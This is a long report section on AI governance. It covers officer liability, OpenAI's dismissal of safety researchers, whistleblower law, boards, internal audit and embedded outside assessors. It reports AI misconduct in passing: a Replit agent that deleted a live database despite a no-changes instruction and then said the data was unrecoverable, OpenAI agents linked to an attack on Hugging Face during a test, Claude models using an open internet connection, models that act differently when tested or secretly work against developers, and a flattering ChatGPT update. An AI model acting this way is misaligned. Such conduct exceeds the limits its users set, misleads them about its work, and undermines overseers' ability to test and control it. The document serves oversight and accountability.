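The clearest evidence that liability makes people more careful comes from nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, studied bank managers there who could lose personal wealth if their banks failed. New laws then protected the property wives brought to a marriage, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital and were slower to admit losses in the depression of the 1870s.

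The date of a manager's wedding has little to do with a bank's other risks, so this comparison isolates a cause better than most research on CROs does. But those managers made the lending decisions themselves and could lose money without anyone proving that they had done wrong. The result therefore supports liability for risk owners much more strongly than it supports prosecuting an officer who only advises them.

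Liability may also put people off the job. In a 2024 survey by the security company Proofpoint, 66 per cent of CISOs said they were concerned about their personal liability. Concerned officers won't necessarily resign, and one who demands insurance and a clear mandate before accepting a post may do the job better. But the people who turn it down could be those with the most to lose, including experienced researchers with other offers.

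The danger of scapegoating is greatest when a company holds an officer accountable without giving them authority. If the head of research can override a safety officer, and both know that regulators will question the officer first, the head of research is in much the same position as the manager who pays only part of the loss from a security breach. It would be fairer to make the person who takes the risk answer for it, and to treat an officer's written objection as a defence if the company overrules it. Officers who hide evidence or lie to investigators should have no such defence. Regulators would also have to consider whether the officer meant the objection, because objections filed with every release as a precaution would be of little use as warnings.

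### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal made the dismissals at OpenAI public on 1 October 2026, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

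OpenAI says it dismissed the three because "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. The company also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

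The researchers published their answer on 8 October, in a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site that had published an article on the subject. They also denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to ensure that its models can still be closely monitored and to honour its commitment to place outside safety assessors within the company. They warned that such abrupt dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak.

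Each of the three also gave a separate account:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.
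- Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Like OpenAI, Korbak and Wang both describe reasons that concern information, but they dispute that they did anything wrong. A developer has good reason to control some safety information, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help an attacker. But safety staff who work with outsiders handle such information every day, so they can break a vague rule more easily than most employees can, and a company that wanted to dismiss them could easily find a reason.

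OpenAI has not disclosed which rules each person broke, what harm resulted or what its investigators found. It is also unclear who made the final decision, whether anyone on the board approved it beforehand, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a product engineer for the same conduct. The last question matters most, since the company could be right about the breach and still have punished it more harshly because of who committed it.

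Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. By his account, then, the message came from the head of safety rather than from the business side. Protecting the head of a safety department from dismissal does not necessarily protect the people who work there. The Basel Committee's rules cover only the CRO, and none of the three held a comparable post.

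OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent some time in safety. The company alleged that they had leaked confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In a later podcast interview, Aschenbrenner gave an account that *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* presents only as his version. He said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, and that he had earlier upset managers by sharing a memo about weak security with board members. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

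Two similar disputes suggest that OpenAI's staff did not share an understanding of what they could tell outsiders. A written list of permitted recipients would help both sides. So would a rule that someone outside the safety and research departments must review the evidence before the company dismisses a safety employee over sharing information. The reviewer could keep the details confidential, much as bank supervisors do.

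### Jacob Coxon's testimony

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of model training, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that neither company was acting responsibly (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares that he would have received two months later (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). He still held shares in OpenAI.

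On 5 October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council that people would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He described companies with a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). He added that AI wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

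Most of this was a prediction. Coxon had told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. The claim about unchecked code is more useful to a regulator, because someone with access to the company's records could test it.

Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment on Coxon's resignation, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon about the dangers. He wrote in a personal post that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The post is some evidence that a senior employee could criticise the company openly and expect to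 keep his job. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the heads of other developers in saying that AI development needed to slow down.

At the hearing, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for severe dangers, said the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that getting AI wrong would have real consequences. Izaguirre does not report whether Graham replied directly to Coxon's description of the company's culture. Coxon testified voluntarily, while two other former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI and Alex Turner from Google DeepMind, appeared under subpoena. A subpoena can make it harder for a former employer to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a witness.

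### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

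An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard suits cases in which only the company knows why it dismissed somebody.

The main gap is that the definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may not, and contractors do not. Other laws fill some of the gaps.

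| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Main gap for model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, to the authorities or certain people inside the company | Other staff, contractors and everyday model failures |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | A suspected violation of any law, to the authorities or certain people inside the company | Dangerous behaviour that breaks no law |
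| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A suspected violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public, to a supervisor or public body | Vague or long-term dangers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the EU's AI Act, since August 2026, and of many other EU laws | Dangerous behaviour that breaks no EU law |

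Coxon would have had trouble relying on SB 53 if Anthropic had dismissed him for his posts. He worked on training rather than safety incidents, and he posted publicly, whereas the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people within the company. The EU directive protects some public disclosures, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

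Korbak and Balesni are more likely to count as covered employees, but SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient. A developer can therefore invite an outside assessor and still punish an employee for telling the assessor too much, unless another law or the developer's own contract forbids this. Developers could close the gap themselves by promising in writing not to punish staff for answering an assessor's questions honestly.

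The New York council is also considering whether to give whistleblowers part of any fine a company pays. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said they deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, provides some support for rewards. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where federal law often entitles them to a share of the money recovered, but only 14 per cent in other industries.

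Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards for whistleblowers, and cases of fraud against the government produce large sums to share. The False Claims Act, the federal law behind those rewards, gives a successful whistleblower between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. At the same percentages, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a year.

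## Boards, internal audit and outside assessors

Most of the protections a safety officer can have inside a company depend on the board of directors. Directors can stop the chief executive from dismissing the officer and hear objections that the chief executive would rather not pass on. They can also dismiss the chief executive, which no executive can do. But most directors work part-time, and they learn about the company largely from the people they are supposed to supervise.

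In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

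Dismissing a chief executive is so drastic that a board may be forced to reverse it. A board that wants to influence what a company does with its models therefore needs smaller powers that it can use often, such as delaying a release, and it needs to know about releases in advance.

### How warnings get lost on the way up

As Schuett points out in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear, just as a head of research may soften a tester's findings.

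If serious warnings must pass through three managers, and each passes on 80 per cent of those they receive, only 51 per cent reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the safety officer also meets the board privately and raises 80 per cent of serious warnings there, about 90 per cent reach it. This assumes that the two routes fail for unrelated reasons. A private meeting will not help if the officer never learns of a dangerous test.

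Access to the officer also helps little if no director can follow a technical answer or ask a good follow-up question. Directors with four hours to cover the whole company may spend ten minutes on its models.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies in California and held their deposits. Its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss on selling some of them, customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

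The bank had no chief risk officer (CRO) for about eight months of 2022, although the Federal Reserve's rules required one. The vacancy left the board without a senior risk officer to question while interest rates were rising fastest. It was probably not the main cause of the failure, because the bank had bought most of the bonds while it still had a CRO.

The Federal Reserve published a review of the failure in April 2023, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. It concluded that management had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the board had not held management accountable for them. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 its managers made the risk look smaller by changing the assumptions in their model, much as JPMorgan's managers had done ten years earlier. Reports to the board did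 not highlight the bank's liquidity problems until November 2022. The board had also approved executive pay that depended on short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk.

According to the bank's annual statement to shareholders, the board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from 7 in 2021. Ellul and Yerramilli's index treats frequent meetings as a sign of strong risk management, but extra meetings achieve little if directors keep receiving the same reassuring reports.

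In May 2022, supervisors told the bank that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all deficient. Barr's review also criticised the supervisors for being too slow to make the bank fix its problems. The Federal Reserve was partly judging its own work, and with hindsight. Even so, a clear outside warning came ten months before the bank failed, so a lack of information does not fully excuse the board.

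### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first four members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), who would have been reviewing his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

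The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, not the company. It has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. It can demand precautions or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own release standards. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information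 as board members.

Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett called this a "pretty active role" in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It is more than most boards have promised in public. OpenAI must also warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over the agreement. The directors therefore answer to somebody outside the company, which is unusual for an American AI developer.

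Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony but points out that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee stopped a dangerous release or postponed a safe one by a few days.

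The coalition also doubts that the committee can keep up with the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about what is reasonable. So the committee could probably get analysts if the foundation insisted on them.

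Such a dispute would be odd. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned campaign page, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to insist as foundation directors on something they had refused as company directors.

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Kolter has the right to see everything the company's board sees, but that would not have helped if the board had not been told either.

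The agreement expressly mentions halting the release of a model, but the attack happened during a test. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so its approval right may extend to training and testing. The contract that would settle this is not public.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. He had led work on aligning models at OpenAI and later advised the US government on AI. The foundation said he would also be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

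The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that within a year the foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Christiano became the second such director about six weeks before the deadline.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all developers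 by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

A director who can spot what is missing from a training report addresses one of the committee's weaknesses, but not its shortage of time. Christiano's public estimates may also make it harder for him to stay silent about a decision he considers reckless, although the other members can outvote him.

### Boards at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

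Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep some control of the company away from investors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five. The trustees' main power is to choose directors, and they used it to appoint the technology executives Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025.

The trust's influence over any particular model is mostly indirect, since the trustees choose directors and the directors supervise the chief executive. The exception is when a risk report needs approval from both the board and the trust. Neither is known to have refused a report or delayed a model. That could mean that Anthropic's executives have made good decisions, that they change their plans before asking for approval, or that the trustees rarely object. According to Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust, a large enough majority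 of shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent. This may discourage the trustees from using their power too boldly.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives general oversight of risk to its board's Audit and Compliance Committee. In 2024, shareholders voted down a proposal to add AI to the committee's written duties. The vote is weak evidence of what most investors wanted, because Google's two founders hold just over half of the votes. Alphabet's board is not known to have stopped or delayed a model. Google closed its external advisory council on technology a week after announcing it, as Schuett recounts.

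Microsoft's board assigns responsible AI to its Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee, which also covers climate change and government relations. The committee is not publicly known to have used its authority to stop a model. Microsoft and OpenAI also had a Deployment Safety Board, made up of staff from both companies, that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024. The incident suggests that when a board must approve releases, someone needs to check that staff seek its approval.

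Boards also do much of their work in private, and a chief executive may drop a plan after one sceptical question from a director. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that a board does nothing, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell an influential board from a passive one. OpenAI's committee is the only one of these bodies whose chair has described under oath its use of the power.

### The case for internal audit

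An internal audit team, the last of the three lines, works for the board inside the company. The chief audit executive leads the team, and managers may not interfere with its work. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer (CRO) tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive advises it on how far to trust the CRO's figures.

Internal auditors at an AI developer could find weak safety practices before they cause harm, and employees could bring concerns to them without going through their own managers. Unlike outside auditors, who usually see a company at one point in time, internal auditors would be there all year and could learn how people really behave when a deadline is near.

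In a survey of 51 experts that Schuett cites, 86 per cent agreed that developers aiming for artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team. The survey measures expert opinion, and Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits. An internal audit team also adds cost and delay. Silicon Valley Bank had internal auditors, but the Federal Reserve's supervisors found their work inadequate.

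### Designing an audit team for an AI developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices: what to audit, who should do the auditing, how often, and what the auditors may see.

An audit can examine subjects at three levels, one of which is the model itself. Checking a model directly gives the best evidence about what it can do, but the results go out of date quickly.

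| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and safeguards work | Quickly | High |
| Systems around the model | Access controls, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, who can override them and what reaches the board | Slowest | Low |

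If a developer audits only the cheapest level, auditors may find tidy committees and well-written policies while the technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, which had rules for fixing software flaws but did not fix a critical one. Checks at the middle level can reveal such failures. An auditor who tried to reach the internet from every test environment, including those run by contractors, might have found the open connection that Claude models used in 2026.

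In-house auditors know the company and can work inside its secure systems, but outsiders may doubt that a developer can assess itself impartially. In-house auditors may also have to audit controls they recently helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, although it may want to sell the company other services. It would also need access to secrets that a developer has good reason to protect. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change its arrangements as it grows. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

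Annual audits are normal in other industries but may be too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. They suggest annual reviews for governance, which changes slowly, and more frequent ones for high-risk areas after an incident. A quick review of a new problem could take six to eight weeks. That is still longer than OpenAI's longest known pause with a fixed end in 2026, so an audit could not be the main safeguard in an emergency, but auditors could check afterwards whether the company had met its own conditions for restarting.

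The fourth choice, access, largely determines how useful the others are. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a rule exists, but needs interviews, incident records and computer logs to find out whether people follow it. Developers can limit the risk of leaks by giving different auditors different levels of access, having them work in a secure room, or ending their access when the job is done.

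### Whether developers have internal auditors

In 2023, Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although the big technology companies seemed to have them. Alphabet's auditors could presumably examine Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns.

By December 2025, outside groups were testing particular models and safeguards for several developers, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about these developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety policies. No developer is publicly known to have internal auditors who report to the board on model-behaviour risk.

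OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public. If they list on the New York Stock Exchange, they will need an internal audit function within a year of listing, though Nasdaq has no such requirement. A newly listed developer's internal auditors would probably begin with its accounts, so the board would have to ask them specifically to examine its models. OpenAI promised California an Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee existed.

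### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Developers have long let outsiders test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that this is too late, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face arise much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo wanted assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

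Anthropic promised a programme of embedded outside assessments before OpenAI did. In September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give independent assessors "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will take part.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
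| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site, without pay from OpenAI |

The assessors can do useful work, since outside reviewers had already found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring. But they differ in how independent they are. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered Goodfire's role close to contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. METR and Apollo, by contrast, will check claims that OpenAI might prefer to be true.

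Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one outside assessor's terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many records of past training and test runs, and safety case documents. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI pays for computing power and must approve each person Transluce sends.

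If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or secrecy, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise a concern with the committee directly, so executives cannot keep a dispute from reaching directors.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results on unreleased models, although it can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. The committee will receive the full version. This is perhaps the most valuable term in the agreement for the directors, because it gives them findings that OpenAI's managers have not edited, though the directors still need the time and staff to read them.

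Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the limits of its own work as essential. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that a safety claim was false.

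### The objection that access falls short

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots.

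If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Putting this rule in writing gives staff a clearer idea of what is allowed, which is useful because OpenAI had recently dismissed a researcher in a dispute over how he communicated with METR. But the employees with the most to tell an assessor may be the ones who least want their managers to know about the conversation. They could still report concerns through other channels, so the rule does more harm to the assessment than to employees' ability to speak up.

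Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

No law forced OpenAI to let critics into its offices, and few companies in any industry allow this much access. As Mowshowitz argues, people can welcome the programme and still say it does not meet Altman's promise. The shortfall matters because an assessor with limited access can more easily confirm a problem it already suspects than discover one nobody has thought of.

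The first results will show how much the limits matter in practice. Transluce's staff were due to start work in early December, so their six weeks will end in January 2027 at the earliest. Their report will list what they asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

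## Responsibility inside companies that use AI models

A developer's in-house assessors can study how a model behaves in tests, but they do not see the job that an airline or an insurer later gives it. A model that sometimes invents rules can do much more harm answering customers unsupervised than drafting emails that somebody reads before sending.

### What a deployer controls

Most deployers rent a model from its developer over the internet. They cannot retrain it, and they know only what the developer tells them about how it was built. If the model agrees too readily with customers, the deployer can report the fault and work around it until the developer fixes it. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can retrain it and keep the same version for years, but it takes on work the developer would otherwise have done, such as watching for misuse.

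A deployer decides what the model is for, which systems it can use, what data it sees and when a person has to check its work. These choices can matter more than the choice of model. The OCC (2026), one of the US bank supervisors, notes in a framework for its examiners that a simple agent able to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

### What falls between developer and deployer

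The table shows a sensible division of duties. The two companies would have to write much of it into their contract, because the law covers only parts of it.

| Subject | Developer | Deployer | What can fall between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Trains and tests the model and discloses known faults | Tests it on the company's own task | A fault that appears only in that task |
| Permissions | Explains which uses are unsafe | Gives the model only the access it needs | Access that an outside supplier set up and nobody reviewed |
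| Updates | Announces changes and keeps the old version available for a time | Repeats its tests before switching | A change the developer thought too small to announce |
| Incidents | Looks for the same fault among other customers | Stops the system, keeps the records and tells the developer | An investigation that each expects the other to carry out |

Updates are the hardest of these to manage. When OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025, companies whose staff used it had a different assistant within two days, without having chosen the change. OpenAI had tested the new version, but not on those companies' work, and any company that had run its own tests had used an older version.

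Repeating the tests takes preparation. Suppose a company knows from long use that its model gets 2 per cent of cases wrong, and an update raises this to 3 per cent. On 200 old cases, the new version would make about six mistakes instead of the expected four, a difference that could easily be chance. On 2,000 cases, it would make about 60 instead of 40, which would rarely happen by chance. Someone at the company therefore has to collect a large set of cases with known answers before the update arrives, and the contract has to allow enough time to run them.

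### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the journey. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and did not get the reduction.

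In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

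The tribunal's decision against Air Canada does not bind other courts. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a modern language model. The tribunal based its ruling on negligence, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that regularly checked its chatbot's answers against its policies, and kept the results, might therefore have a better defence.

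A court has to decide only which company is liable, not whether the fault lay with Air Canada's web team, its customer service department or whoever kept the fare rules. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. A risk owner would also have had to find out how many other bereaved customers had received the same answer.

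### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

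Replit builds its agent on models from other companies, so at least three parties had some influence over what happened. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions more reliably. Lemkin had kept real records in an experimental project. But Replit was best placed to prevent the damage, because it had designed a product in which an agent writing code could also delete live data, and Lemkin's instruction did not remove that ability.

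Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Most of the public information comes from Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies, but their accounts largely agree. Replit could change the agent's permissions within days, whereas training a more obedient model would have taken its developer much longer, and the model might still have failed occasionally.

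### Candidates for the job

Five executives could plausibly answer for a model that a company uses.

| Candidate | What they know best | Conflict of interest | Power to switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the business unit | The task, the customers and the cost of a mistake | High, because the unit gains from speed and savings | Can stop using it |
| Chief information security officer (CISO) | Access, attacks and computer records | Moderate if the CISO reports to the IT executive who installed it | Can usually cut its access within minutes |
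| Chief risk officer (CRO) | Limits, and how this risk compares with others | Low, unless the CRO's pay depends on profit | Often has to ask someone else |
| Chief AI officer | Models and their suppliers | High if the company judges the officer by how much AI it uses | Depends on the mandate |
| Head of legal or privacy | Contracts, liability and personal data | Low, but may care more about lawsuits than about other harm | Can object, but seldom controls the system |

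The head of the business unit should usually own the risk. This person chooses the task, can change it, and knows whether a wrong answer would waste five minutes of a customer's time or lose them a month's rent. They have the same conflict of interest as a bank's head of lending, and the remedy under the three lines is to add a challenger from outside the unit. A CRO suits that role best, if the company has one. The CISO is well placed to control the technical means of stopping the model, since security staff are often already on call at night.

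A head of claims or customer service who knows little about AI can still decide how many wrong answers the company can tolerate, but they need somebody to explain the test results honestly. A chief AI officer can do this, as well as keep a list of every model in use and negotiate with developers.

Responsibility for shared systems is harder to assign. If 5,000 employees use the same general assistant, no business unit chose it and none can sensibly switch it off for everyone. The chief AI officer or the chief information officer (CIO) could be responsible for the assistant itself, and each unit head for what the unit does with it. If the sales department connects the assistant to its customer records, the head of sales is responsible for that connection.

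### Chief AI officers in the US government

The US government has tried the chief AI officer post on a large scale. At least 57 federal agencies had appointed one by July 2024, on the Biden administration's instructions, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Trump administration kept the post but changed its emphasis. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, told each agency to name an officer to "champion" its AI goals (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*).

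The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". It also makes them responsible for reducing the risks of high-impact AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. They can waive some of the required safeguards. An officer who has promised faster adoption may therefore have to decide whether to waive a safeguard that is slowing a project down.

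This power has some checks. Agencies must publish their waivers with a justification and must pause or stop high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. They must also set up a governance board of relevant officials, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. OMB wants agency heads to let suitable officials throughout the agency accept risk, so the chief AI officer need not be responsible for every risk.

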